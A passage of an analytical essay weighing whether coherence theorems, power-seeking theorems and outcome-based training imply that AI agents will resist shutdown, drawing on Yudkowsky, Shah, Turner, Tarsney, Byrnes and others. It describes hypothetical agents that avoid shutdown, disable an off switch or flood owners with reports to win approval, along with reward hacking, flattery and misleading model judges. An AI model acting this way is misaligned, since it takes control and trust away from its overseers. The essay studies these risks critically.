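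A limit designed for AI might count a difference between histories only if some developer or training process would respond to it. That would also rule out the exact pattern of twitches, since nobody is likely to train a robot to produce it. But developers care whether a robot shuts down on command, so obedience would still count.

Requiring utility to depend only on world-states would rule out valuing obedience for its own sake. But that requirement is premise 4 itself, so a defender can't use it to support the premise without evidence about the agents people are likely to build.

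### Naming the goods in advance

Yudkowsky's examples in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* avoid the problem by specifying at the start what the agent cares about. His hospital administrator has $100 million to spend and wants only to save as many lives as possible. These are some of his options:

| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach nurses better hygiene | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |
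| Buy a dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,000 |
| Pay for a boy's liver transplant | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

Suppose the administrator pays for the transplant and turns down ten dialysis machines that would each save three people. He acts as if a life is worth at least $1 million when he pays for the transplant, but less than about $33,000 when he turns down the machines. No single price fits both decisions, and he could have saved 30 people instead of one for the same money.

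Yudkowsky claims that if no single price per life fits the administrator's choices, he could have saved more lives by moving money around. This may not hold for projects that exceed the budget. An administrator with $100 million can't pay $200 million to save 100,000 people, even though that costs only $2,000 per life. For smaller items, an auditor could test whether his choices are coherent by looking at the hospital's accounts.

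Alice, the fruit trader, fails the same test. When she trades eight apples for two oranges, she acts as if an orange is worth at least four apples. When she then trades an orange for two apples, she acts as if it is worth at most two. No exchange rate fits both trades, which is how she ends up three apples short.

These examples show that coherence can rule out some behaviour. Shah's construction fits any set of hospital accounts, but an administrator can fail Yudkowsky's test. The test works only because Yudkowsky assumes what the administrator wants, as he acknowledges. He also considers an administrator who values one ten-year-old as much as five seventy-year-olds, and would therefore save two children rather than eight old people. This administrator saves six fewer people but wastes nothing by his own standards. If he also cared about keeping a promise to the boy's parents, the transplant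 might not be a waste either. Similarly, Alice might have wanted to do the other trader a favour.

We can apply the test to obedience too. Suppose the tidying robot cares about how many books it shelves and how many shutdown orders it obeys, and values all orders equally. On Monday it obeys an order and leaves 20 books unshelved. On Tuesday it ignores an order to shelve five more books. It would have done better to ignore Monday's order and obey Tuesday's, because it would still have obeyed one order and would have shelved 15 more books. To be coherent, the robot must consistently treat an order as worth the same number of books. But that number could be one or a million, and at a million the robot would hardly ever disobey.

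If the robot cared only about books, the test would count every avoidable shutdown that left books unshelved as a waste. The argument for shutdown resistance depends on this result, but the result comes from leaving obedience off the list of goods.

Some decision theorists define utility only over material goods, and others define it over anything the agent cares about. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks it unfortunate that both projects are called expected utility theory. The shared name makes it easy to start with an example about fruit or money, where waste is obvious, and then apply the conclusion to agents that might care about anything.

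### A description or a guide

Decision theorists also disagree about what "utility" and "preference" mean, as Dreier notes in *Rational preference* (1996). Saying that an agent has a utility function might mean only that the function fits its behaviour, or it might mean that something inside the agent plays the role of a utility function and guides what it does.

Yudkowsky claims only the weaker of these for his administrator. Suppose the administrator accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and has no options in between. A price of $510,000 per life would fit his choices, and so would $590,000, though he may never have thought of either.

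A utility function that merely fits an agent's past behaviour is a poor guide to what the agent will do next. If a robot has been twitching, it may be following a fixed pattern, or it may want to twitch as often as possible, and its record fits both. Only a robot that wants to twitch might resist being unplugged, so to predict whether this one will, we need to know what produces the twitching.

Grace argues that coherence depends on an agent's actual preferences and beliefs, so an observer can't establish it just by finding a utility function that fits the agent's behaviour. In a comment on her essay, Ngo replies that neither she nor anyone else has said clearly what those preferences are inside a real agent. Grace suggests in a footnote that a preference is something like a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo sympathises, because nobody understands minds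 well enough to do much better, but points out that this again defines preferences by behaviour.

Ngo compares utility to the health points of a character in a video game, who dies when the points run out. One could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better, and real people also die if they suffer enough damage. But a doctor designing an artificial liver to have as many health points as possible wouldn't learn anything about how livers work. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, replied that a theorem showing doctors how to set priorities using health points would be a great advance, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that such a theorem could help doctors decide whom to treat first, but not how to design the liver. He thinks people who use utility functions to reason about AI design are making the same mistake as the doctor designing the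 liver.

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that every object maximises some utility function, but argues that something's behaviour will seem goal-directed if it is a good idea to model it as a maximiser. For example, we can predict a chess program's moves in new positions by supposing that it wants to win, but we learn nothing new about a rock by supposing that it wants to stay where it is. This distinction is useful, and we can draw it without finding a utility function inside the program. But the obedient robot would count as goal-directed too, because if its owner supposes that it wants to obey her, she can predict that it will stop when she shouts from another room or leaves it a note.

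Requiring the utility function to be inside the agent doesn't rule out obedience either. No agent could store a separate score for every possible history. With ten possible actions at each of 100 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of actions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A utility function that guides an agent therefore has to take a much shorter form, such as a rule for calculating scores. This excludes most of the functions that Shah's construction can produce, but "shut down when the owner asks, and leave the switch alone" is short enough to store. Getting an agent to apply such a rule as its owner intended may still be hard.

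### Pressure towards coherence

Coherence could still affect agents that already care about something. Grace distinguishes weakly having goals (being drawn towards some outcomes at least some of the time) from strongly having them (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively). She argues that an agent with weak goals has a reason to become an expected-utility maximiser, because its inconsistencies waste things it values. Shah thinks this makes sense but doesn't know how strong the effect is. He is more doubtful that being intelligent leads to having even weak goals.

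AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary Grace wrote soon afterwards, compares an inconsistent agent to a company that keeps switching between three chief executives with different plans. Each spends money undoing the others' work, so the company makes little progress on any plan. An inconsistent agent will become more coherent on its own only if it can notice the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to make fixing it worthwhile, wants to avoid that loss, and can change its own preferences. AI Impacts concludes that the pressure to become coherent exists but may often be too weak to matter.

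AI Impacts also expects agents that become more coherent to keep much the same preferences, with fewer conflicts between them. Suppose a creature will sometimes trade ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen. It will more probably settle on a rate of about twelve than develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. If this is right, few agents will turn into anything like the twitching robot as they become more coherent. That would be a good reason not to dismiss the risk of shutdown resistance just because Shah's construction is possible.

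But the same reasoning applies to an agent that already cares about obeying. If a robot obeys some shutdown orders and ignores others that matter just as much, it could become more coherent by obeying them all or ignoring them all. Its choice will depend on how much it initially cared about obeying compared with finishing its work.

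## Counting goals over world-states and goals over histories

Shah's construction shows that some utility functions lead an agent to accept shutdown. Premise 5 allows for this, since it claims only that most utility functions over world-states rank shutdown below continuing to operate. We can test this claim by drawing such functions at random and counting how many rank shutdown lower.

### One robot, four counts

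Suppose a robot can shut down at once or carry on for five moves. At each move it chooses which of four rooms to be in, and it always gets there. We know nothing about its goals, so we draw its utilities independently from the same distribution, chosen so that ties never happen.

If utility depends only on the final state, there are five outcomes to compare, since the robot ends up either switched off or in one of the four rooms. Each is equally likely to get the highest utility, so shutdown is best one time in five.

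Now let utility depend on the whole history, including the commands the robot's software sends to its motors. Five moves with four options each give 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences of commands. Suppose shutdown cuts power to the motors while the software keeps sending commands, which do nothing. Then 1,024 histories follow each first choice. The best of the 2,048 histories is equally likely to follow either first choice, so shutdown is best half the time.

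But a robot that has fully shut down doesn't send commands. If shutdown ends the history, shutting down leads to only one possible history, and the chance that shutdown is best falls to one in 1,025. The chance is the same if the software keeps running but utility depends only on the robot's position at each step, because a robot without power doesn't move, whatever its software does.

| What utility depends on | Possibilities after shutdown | Possibilities after carrying on | Chance that shutdown is best |
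|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 1 | 4 | 1 in 5 |
| History with commands, which continue after shutdown | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 in 2 |
| History with commands, which shutdown ends | 1 | 1,024 | 1 in 1,025 |
| Sequence of locations | 1 | 1,024 | 1 in 1,025 |

Counting goals over histories instead of states can make shutdown look much better or much worse. It looks better only if we count different commands from a powerless robot as different outcomes, even though the commands have no effect. Even then, the robot that shuts down half the time does so because it likes some sequence of these commands best, not because it respects orders.

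### Why more options usually win

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of the first count. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and each state carries a reward. The chance of reaching each possible next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. An optimal policy earns as much reward as possible over time, and the model can give later rewards less weight.

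Their theorems don't require a probability for each goal. Any five different rewards, such as 9, 4, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the robot's five final states in 120 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 24 of these. In each of the 24, swapping shutdown's reward with that of any of the four rooms makes that room the best state. This gives 4 × 24 = 96 assignments in which the robot does better by carrying on.

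The theorems define "most" by counting reshufflings of this sort. Suppose that, after we relabel some states, the options that follow one action include all those that follow another. Then, under suitable conditions, for any choice of rewards, at least as many reshufflings of those rewards favour the first action as the second.

The shutdown result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Only where such an agent ends up in the long run affects that average, and once it has shut down it can't reach any other state. It will therefore tend to avoid shutdown if it could settle in several other states. Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man as an example. A player caught by a ghost is stuck at "game over", while a living player can still reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of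 them don't resemble the game's scoring system.

Impatience can weaken this tendency. Suppose our robot had to pass through a hallway before reaching any of the rooms, and cared only about the next state. It would compare being off with being in the hallway, and shutdown would be best for half of the possible goals.

The AI researcher Alexander Turner, the paper's lead author, later examined which kinds of utility function produce the tendency. He imagined an agent that sees a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and its later actions have no effect on what it sees. He compared three kinds of goal:

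- For utility functions over sequences of images, the tendency to avoid dying is extremely strong.
- For rewards on states, it is weaker. An agent that maximises average reward cares only about the last image, and there are far fewer last images than sequences.
- For utility functions over action-observation histories, which include the agent's actions as well as the images, it disappears. For every such function, exactly as many reshufflings favour dying as favour flipping the second pixel instead.

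Turner concluded that optimal behaviour for utility functions of the last kind will tend to look like random twitching. His proof assumes that actions have predictable effects and that the same number of histories follow each first action. The second assumption means that a dead agent must still count as "acting", like our robot with no power to its motors. He didn't expect chance events to restore much of a tendency, but he didn't work that case out.

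He also pointed out that we can turn a goal over action-observation histories into a goal over observations by letting the agent observe its previous action. The count therefore depends on which differences can affect utility, whether we call them actions or observations.

A commenter on Turner's work described a similar effect in a chess program that gave every position a random score. When the program played against itself, the side that looked further ahead still won more often. A move that leads to more positions is more likely to lead to one with a very high score, so the program favoured moves that kept its pieces mobile, which is usually good chess.

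Real agents are rarely optimal and can't see everything about their situation. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to many other ways of making decisions. The main condition is that the decision process is retargetable, which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect its choices towards the larger set of options.

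### What rewards can't express

Any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories, but the same isn't true of reward functions that depend only on the current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of histories of a fixed length. They found that some environments have tasks that no such reward function can express. They also gave efficient methods for checking whether a suitable reward function exists and constructing one if it does.

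For example, suppose a robot greets one visitor in the hall and then another in the garden, each time by bowing or shaking hands. Its owner wants it to greet both the same way but doesn't mind which, and the state doesn't record how it greeted the first visitor.

| | Bow | Handshake |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the hall | a | b |
| Reward in the garden | c | d |

If the robot greets both visitors the same way, it earns *a* + *c* or *b* + *d*. If it greets them differently, it earns *a* + *d* or *b* + *c*. Each pair of totals adds up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the two totals for equal treatment can't both be higher than the two for unequal treatment. A utility function over histories can assign 1 to histories where the robot treats the visitors equally and 0 to all others.

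*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes another limit. Two policies both keep an agent in its starting state and differ only in what it would do in a second state that it never reaches. They always earn the same reward, so no reward function can rank one above the other. Similarly, one robot might be disposed to obey a shutdown order and another to ignore it, but if both lock the door so that no order ever arrives, the same things happen in both cases. Neither a reward function nor a utility function over histories can then rank one robot above the other.

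We can remove the first limit by adding more information to the state. If the state records how the robot greeted the first visitor, we can reward the robot for greeting the second the same way. If the state records whether an order has arrived, we can reward the robot for being off after an order and for tidying the rest of the time. But if each state records the whole history, rewards can again fit any behaviour. Both premise 4 and the count therefore depend on a limit to what a state can record.

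### Goals that fit the training

Developers don't choose reward functions at random, and a trained agent may not adopt the goal that its developers rewarded. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to take training into account. They consider an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to make successful actions more likely. They assume that the agent learns a reward function as its goal, and that it is equally likely to learn any reward function for which its behaviour in training was optimal.

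One example is CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin at the end of each level. Its behaviour in training fitted two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. It never encountered the shutdown state in training, and it can't return to any state it did encounter. We can therefore swap the rewards of the states it can now reach, and the new reward function will fit its training just as well.

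Suppose being off has a reward of 12, which the robot collects once, and being in the library has a reward of 2. The robot can be in the library at the next step and at every second step after that. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, all those visits together are worth as much as

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … ≈ 5.3

immediate visits. The library is therefore worth about 10.5 in total. If the robot has no better alternative, it shuts down for 12. If we swap the two rewards, the library is worth about 63 and shutting down is worth 2, so the robot carries on.

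The same swap works for any state that the agent can keep returning to, as long as the visits together are worth more than one immediate visit. If shutting down was optimal, it must have had a higher reward than that state. After the swap, the state has the higher reward, and the agent can collect it repeatedly. The swap may not work if the state is too far away. If the robot first reached the library at the 21st step, all its visits there would together be worth only about 0.64 times as much as one immediate visit.

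If there are *n* suitable states, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that favour carrying on. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the agent will avoid shutdown for at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit its training, or four-fifths if there are four suitable states. They describe their assumptions as simplifications and call for research on how likely those assumptions are to hold.

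In his 2026 paper, Thorstad objects to the assumption that every goal that fits the training is equally likely. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time. The person could walk away, steal the snake, kill it or use it to scare children. If past experience had no bearing on new situations, walking away would be no more likely than stealing the snake, and each extra option would make walking away less likely. But people who have learned not to steal don't need separate training to avoid stealing an albino snake.

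Thorstad argues that AI systems also learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them in new situations. An agent might likewise learn from similar cases to honour shutdown requests. He accepts that developers may have reason to worry if training includes few shutdown requests. But that worry is about how much agents learn from training, and the theorem assumes that they learn nothing about new situations.

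CoinRun supports part of his objection. Most reward functions that fit the agent's training would give arbitrary rewards in levels it had never seen, so an agent pursuing one chosen at random would probably have wandered. The real agent ran straight to the end, so training had shaped its behaviour in the new levels, though not as its developers intended. This makes n/(n + 1) a poor estimate for trained agents, but an agent could still learn a goal that leads it to avoid shutdown.

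### Predicting behaviour from ignorance

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asks what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He finds that it would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and keep more choices open.

The first tendency arises because a gamble's utility is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, and averages are less often extreme than single values. Suppose an agent can have A for sure, D for sure, or a coin flip between B and C, and we draw the four utilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The coin flip is best 7 times in 24 (about 29%), less often than the third of the time we would see if all three options were equally likely to be best.

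This matters for shutdown because carrying on usually offers more choices but leaves more to chance. In our first count, the four rooms made shutdown less likely to be best only because the robot could choose between them. If it ended up in a random room instead, carrying on would be worth the average of the four utilities. With a symmetric distribution of utilities, shutdown would then be best half the time. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow told a commenter that he had no idea which tendency would be stronger in a particular decision. He thought critics of his analysis would most naturally object to its distribution of desires, but he wanted them to say which distribution they would use instead.

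*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) makes fewer assumptions about the distribution of utility functions. It assumes that the distribution treats all outcomes alike, leaves out no range of utility functions, and assigns zero probability to agents that value every outcome equally. Tarsney proves that if one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, an expected-utility maximiser with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If a surviving agent could always get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing, survival is at least as good as death by this standard, and usually better.

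Most real choices don't fit this pattern, because they open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and always predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. For example, suppose there are ten outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest.

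| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| Values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent that would be satisfied with every outcome but one wants to avoid that outcome, while an agent that would be satisfied with only one outcome wants a better chance of getting it. We therefore need to know something about an agent's goals to predict which position it will choose.

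Tarsney thinks the prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, because nearly any goal is easier to achieve with that much power. It is weaker in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power is risky. Even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be alarming, so Tarsney would rather know how likely it is to seek power when success is doubtful and failure would have serious consequences for it.

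An agent may also care about its own actions, and so dislike the act of seeking power. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about its goals, it is just as likely to enjoy it. We can add this to our first count by giving the robot a random liking for each of its two first choices, on top of the utility of the final state. If these likings are weak, shutdown is still best about one time in five. As they get stronger, the chance rises towards one half but never passes it. Random likings therefore make the robot harder to predict, but don't make it favour shutdown. Only a goal that specifically favours shutdown, such as respect for people's orders, could do that.

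### Possible goals and actual goals

Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be even roughly random. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that counting reward functions ignores the fact that people choose them. We want to know what will happen given the choices designers make, and a count of all possible reward functions shows at most that designers need to use some judgment. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

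Simpler goals may be more likely to arise, so a more realistic count would give them more weight. In a discussion of Turner's results, Shah suggested that this would still favour goals that avoid shutdown, because we can describe each of them as a shutdown-favouring goal plus a swap. Another commenter pointed out that specifying the swap reduces the goal's weight. If each extra bit in a goal's description halves its weight, and it takes 10 bits to specify one of 1,024 swaps, then each swapped goal gets only 1/1,024 of the original's weight, and all 1,024 together weigh no more than the original. Describing how the swap works takes further bits, which reduces their weight even more. Shah withdrew the argument. Goals that avoid shutdown may still have more weight, because some have simpler descriptions of their own, but we can't infer this from the number of swaps.

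Turner now thinks his claims about which utility functions produce the tendency are technically correct but irrelevant to alignment in practice. He argues that real agents don't follow optimal policies, and that reward mainly adjusts a neural network during training, so we shouldn't treat the reward function as the agent's goal.

A count of possible goals is good evidence about actual goals only if the process that produces goals is about equally likely to produce each possible one. Nobody has shown that AI development works this way, and CoinRun suggests that it doesn't. The theorems do support a conditional version of premise 5. If an agent's goals concern only states of the world, and nothing in its design or training favours shutdown, it will rarely happen to be content to shut down when it has many other options. But the theorems on rewards don't support premise 4, because they assume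 that goals attach to states.

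## Whether training gives agents goals about outcomes

Developers often train AI systems by grading results, such as whether software passes its tests. If this tends to produce agents that care only about results, that would support premise 4, which coherence does not do. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2026, in a comment on the 2018 post where Shah set out his construction. Unlike arguments that draw utility functions at random, this one is about where an agent's goals come from.

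### Grading by results

In his comment, Yudkowsky argues that an agent that keeps paying for circular trades, like the diner with his pizza slices, gets less done, so training that grades later results will discourage such trades. He thinks natural selection has had the same effect on animals, which mostly behave as though they ranked the things they want. Shah's construction allows for an agent that prefers histories full of circular trades, but Yudkowsky replies that training would remove that preference. As evidence, he cites an incident in which OpenAI's AI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argues that an agent with arbitrary preferences about each small step would have been too incoherent to do this.

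One reply accepted most of this but said that the argument needs both a reason to think that outcomes are what matters to the agent and a reason to think that caring about outcomes leads to dangerous behaviour such as resisting shutdown. Training on results can supply the first, but that is a claim about what developers do and is not part of any coherence theorem. The commenter expected powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but thought it important that nobody had proved this, because the lack of a proof leaves designers some room to build something else.

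Another example in the discussion was a class of teenagers playing a stock-market game with pretend money. They want the prices to show funny numbers and don't care about finishing rich, so they pass up easy profits. Someone replied that these players would soon run out of money, leaving only those who behave coherently. That is true of a market, because players need money to keep trading. But if a teacher sent players out for ignoring her, the ones left would be those who listen to teachers.

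Whether training favours obedience to stop orders depends on whether those orders occur in training and how obedience is scored. Suppose a tidying robot scores one point per book and shelves 50 books in a normal session, but only 30 if it obeys an order to stop partway through. If no such order is given during training, a robot that aims to obey scores the same as one that aims only to shelve books, so training favours neither. If an order comes in one session out of ten and only books count, the obedient robot averages 48 points and the other averages 50. Training will then tend to remove obedience, just as it removes a tendency to make circular trades. But if obeying an order also earns 30 points, the obedient robot averages 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 60 = 51, and training favours it.

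Training works against preferences that lower an agent's reward, whether they concern world-states or histories. Training supports premise 4 only if the graders ignore how the agent gets its results.

When Shah reviewed his own post about a year after writing it, he was more inclined to expect agents with goals. He now thought reinforcement learning with large neural networks was more likely to lead to powerful AI, though it wasn't clear to him that the resulting AI would be goal-directed.

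He still didn't think the VNM theorem was a reason to expect danger. To show how little the theorem contributes, he imagined an AI that could predict everything. It would not need probabilities, and the axioms would require little more than that it rank outcomes consistently. If such an AI would still be dangerous, the danger must come from which outcomes it ranks highest.

### Whether incoherent agents reform

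Grace suggests three ways the disadvantages of incoherence could change an agent. The agent might repair its own preferences, its designers or a selection process might repair them, or coherent agents might outcompete the rest. Yudkowsky's argument about training falls under the second. Grace agrees with Shah that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, but points out that it could still make some behaviour more likely.

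One of her examples is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the classes they upgraded for. If the assistant is really trying to get a good membership and save money, it has a reason to change its behaviour, even though an observer could explain the purchases by saying that it liked this sequence of them.

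Grace compares this to two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy sitting there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. We expect the second couple to drive off once they settle the argument.

As Grace notes, people still violate expected utility in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, so the pressure on them to become coherent can't have been very strong, though incoherence may be easier to fix in software than in people.

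An incoherent agent may have no reason, by its own lights, to become coherent, as Grace acknowledges in a footnote. The diner who pays a penny, makes three swaps and ends up with the slice he started with would rather have his penny back, but he also thinks that every swap improved his dinner. The money pump counts as an objection to his preferences only if he gives more weight to comparing the end with the beginning than to comparing each slice with the one before. And if he does decide to reform, his preferences don't tell him which of the three to give up.

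Grace guesses that incoherent creatures often want to reform in practice. An AI's owner has a simpler reason to reform it. In another of her examples, someone refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and then their AI buys them one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The AI may be coherent, since a red ball on a Tuesday can count as a separate outcome, but its owner will still want to fix it.

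That kind of pressure pushes an AI towards what its owner wants. An owner who wants an AI to stop when told will also count disobedience as a fault.

### Agents assumed to have goals

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy thinks Shah refuted a claim that Yudkowsky hadn't meant to make. On Kosoy's reading, the coherence arguments assume that an agent is goal-directed and show that expected utility is the right mathematics for describing it. Kosoy agrees with Shah that even this conclusion has little content unless we limit which utility functions are allowed. If this reading is right, steps 1 to 3 of the argument for shutdown resistance can't help establish that an agent has goals about the world, because they already assume that it does.

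Kosoy still expects goals to matter, because protecting the world from dangerous AI would take long-term planning, and an AI that can do this is almost by definition goal-directed. Shah replied that a program can plan without trying to survive, as Google Maps does when it finds a route for a person to drive. Kosoy answered that Google Maps works within a map that people gave it, whereas a general intelligence builds its own picture of the world, and any good enough picture will show that resources and survival are useful. Kosoy added that someone who carries out an AI's plan without understanding it is effectively an extension of that AI.

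Kosoy's first answer doesn't show that an agent will resist shutdown, because an agent can know that staying on would be useful without wanting to stay on. The point about plans is more worrying. A program that searches only for the plan with the best result may return one that works by keeping people from interrupting, even if the program has no goal of surviving.

Training on results might teach a program to get other programs closed, even if it has no information about them. One commenter on Shah's post noted that chess programs had become superhuman without trying to close other programs to free up computing power. Another described how a chess program could learn to do this. If its search used up the computer's memory, the operating system might close other programs to free some. The chess program could then search further and win more games, so training would reinforce the kind of search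 that used up the memory.

Fernandez tests whether a system has goals by asking whether it is a good idea to model it as a maximiser. He expects that most systems more intelligent than us will pass this test, and that those that pass will usually try to gain computing power and stay switched on.

Shah objected that this proves too much. Some of his relatives can best predict their laptops by imagining that the laptops want things, but that doesn't mean the laptops might take over. A commenter replied that mice have goals too, and that a system becomes more dangerous as the best model of it becomes a more powerful optimiser. Another commenter pointed out that Fernandez's test is of little use for a proposed AI, because to apply it we would have to work out how the AI would behave, and we would then already know whether it would turn against us.

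### Why obedience might be unnatural

Besides citing the theorems, Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that corrigibility conflicts with reasoning about consequences, which gives an agent a reason to avoid being shut down whatever its goal is. He compares training an AI to accept correction with training a system on arithmetic until it grasps the general method, and then teaching it that 222 + 222 = 555. The system may learn to give that answer on problems like the ones in training, but he expects it to use the general method on very different problems. He also warns that some reasons to resist correction may only occur to an AI once it is highly intelligent, so developers wouldn't see the problem in weaker systems.

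Soares argued the same year that an AI's abilities are likely to carry over to new situations much better than the values it learned in training. He compared this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people didn't end up caring about that above all else, and many use contraception.

The worry is clearest for an agent that has learned to get round obstacles such as locked doors, lost passwords and power cuts. An order to shut down would stop its work too, so the agent must learn to make an exception for that obstacle. It must also recognise the obstacle in unfamiliar forms, such as an owner cancelling the contract for the server it runs on. Meanwhile, every other task it practises makes it better at getting round obstacles.

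The comparison with arithmetic is less convincing. Shutting down is a mistake only for an agent that has more to gain by staying on, whereas 555 is the wrong answer whatever anyone wants. If an agent wants to comply, reasoning better about consequences will help it comply. Yudkowsky's analogy works if learning to plan well also gives an agent goals that concern only outcomes, which is what premise 4 was supposed to establish.

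Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offers a reason to expect training to give agents goals about outcomes in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). An AI that could found a company and run it for years can't be choosing its actions at random. Byrnes sees only two practical ways it could choose them, by searching for actions that lead to what it wants or by imitating people who know what to do. An AI that searches tends to find ways around rules, so one that starts with the rule that lying is bad may end up acting on the rule that getting caught is bad. Imitation is safer because most of the people the AI copies aren't ruthless. But Byrnes doesn't expect imitation to lead to superintelligence, so he expects superintelligent AI to be ruthless unless somebody finds a way to prevent it.

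Byrnes imagines sealing millions of AI systems in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and opening it to find as much new science as humanity has produced. He thinks the systems would have to decide which new ideas to keep by judging their results, to stop errors from piling up, and that the influence of imitation would fade over the centuries.

A commenter replied that humanity made this kind of progress without most people becoming ruthless. Byrnes says in the post that evolution gave people social instincts, and that nobody yet knows how to give AI an equivalent. But people show that a mind can be very good at finding what works and still care about how it treats others. Judging ideas by their results doesn't require judging everything that way. For example, a scientist can drop a theory because an experiment contradicted it, and still keep a promise even if she loses a publication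 by doing so.

### Caring about results and conduct together

Byrnes himself had described an agent of this kind in a 2021 post, *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. The agent would score each possible plan on how well the plan fits a goal, such as getting a factory built, and on how well it fits the idea that people remain in control. People have to remain in control throughout the plan, because an agent that cared only about who was in control at the end could take over now and hand control back later.

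Suppose the agent adds the two scores together and is considering three plans.

| Plan | Factory | People in control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval at each stage, and stop if told to | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Disable the off switch and build without asking | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Send the owners so many reports that they approve everything unread | 10 | 7 | 17 |

The agent won't disable the switch, even though disabling it would help the factory. Byrnes argued that it also wouldn't remove its own concern for keeping people in control, or build a successor without that concern, because a plan to do so would score badly on control. Its choices fit a single utility function over histories, so it is coherent, and it can be a very capable planner. This answers the claim that an obedient agent can't plan competently.

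The third plan is the difficult one. An agent with a rough idea of control might score it at 7 because nobody has stopped the owners from saying no, but the owners would probably give it a 2 if they understood what was going on. Byrnes accepted that the agent's idea of control might fail in unfamiliar situations. The harder an agent searches for plans that score well, the more likely it is to find one that scores well because its idea of control is flawed. The agent could ask its owners what they would think of the plan, but it would do so only if it cared enough about the answer.

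Although Byrnes proposes such an agent, his 2026 post predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will produce ruthless agents by default. He therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about whether a designer could avoid this.

### How companies train current models

Companies train current language models with several kinds of feedback. In *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (August 2026), Byrnes argues that each leads to a different kind of bad behaviour.

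| Source of feedback | What training encourages | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Examples to imitate | Text like the examples | Human vices, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged a journalist to leave his wife |
| Human approval | Answers that people prefer | Flattery, as with OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| An automatic checker | Results that pass the check | Passing by any means, as in the Hugging Face hack |
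| Approval from another model | Work that satisfies the model acting as judge | Misleading the judge, especially on hard tasks |

Yudkowsky's argument fits automatic checkers best, because a checker that runs a program's tests gives the same result however the program came to pass them. A model acting as judge can read a record of everything the agent did, along with instructions about what counts as acceptable, so it can mark the agent down for ignoring an order even if the work turned out well. Byrnes doesn't expect this kind of feedback to make agents ruthlessly literal, because the judge can understand roughly what the instructions were meant to achieve.

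Some of this feedback is explicitly about oversight. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, said that they must not adopt self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals of their own. A revision in October 2026 made faithfulness to human intent the foundation and kept the models subject to human oversight. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asked them not to undermine people's ability to correct them or shut them down, even when this conflicted with their other values. A preference for not undermining oversight is a preference about how events unfold, much like the one in Byrnes's proposal.

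A company may reward behaviour it didn't intend to. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) warn that the reward signals used in alignment are so complex that it is often unclear which behaviour they encourage. They built a tool that breaks a reward signal into a short, weighted list of objectives in ordinary language. It could show, for example, that a signal meant to reward obedience mostly rewards polite replies to orders. But developers who knew what a signal rewards still wouldn't know which goal the model had learned from it.

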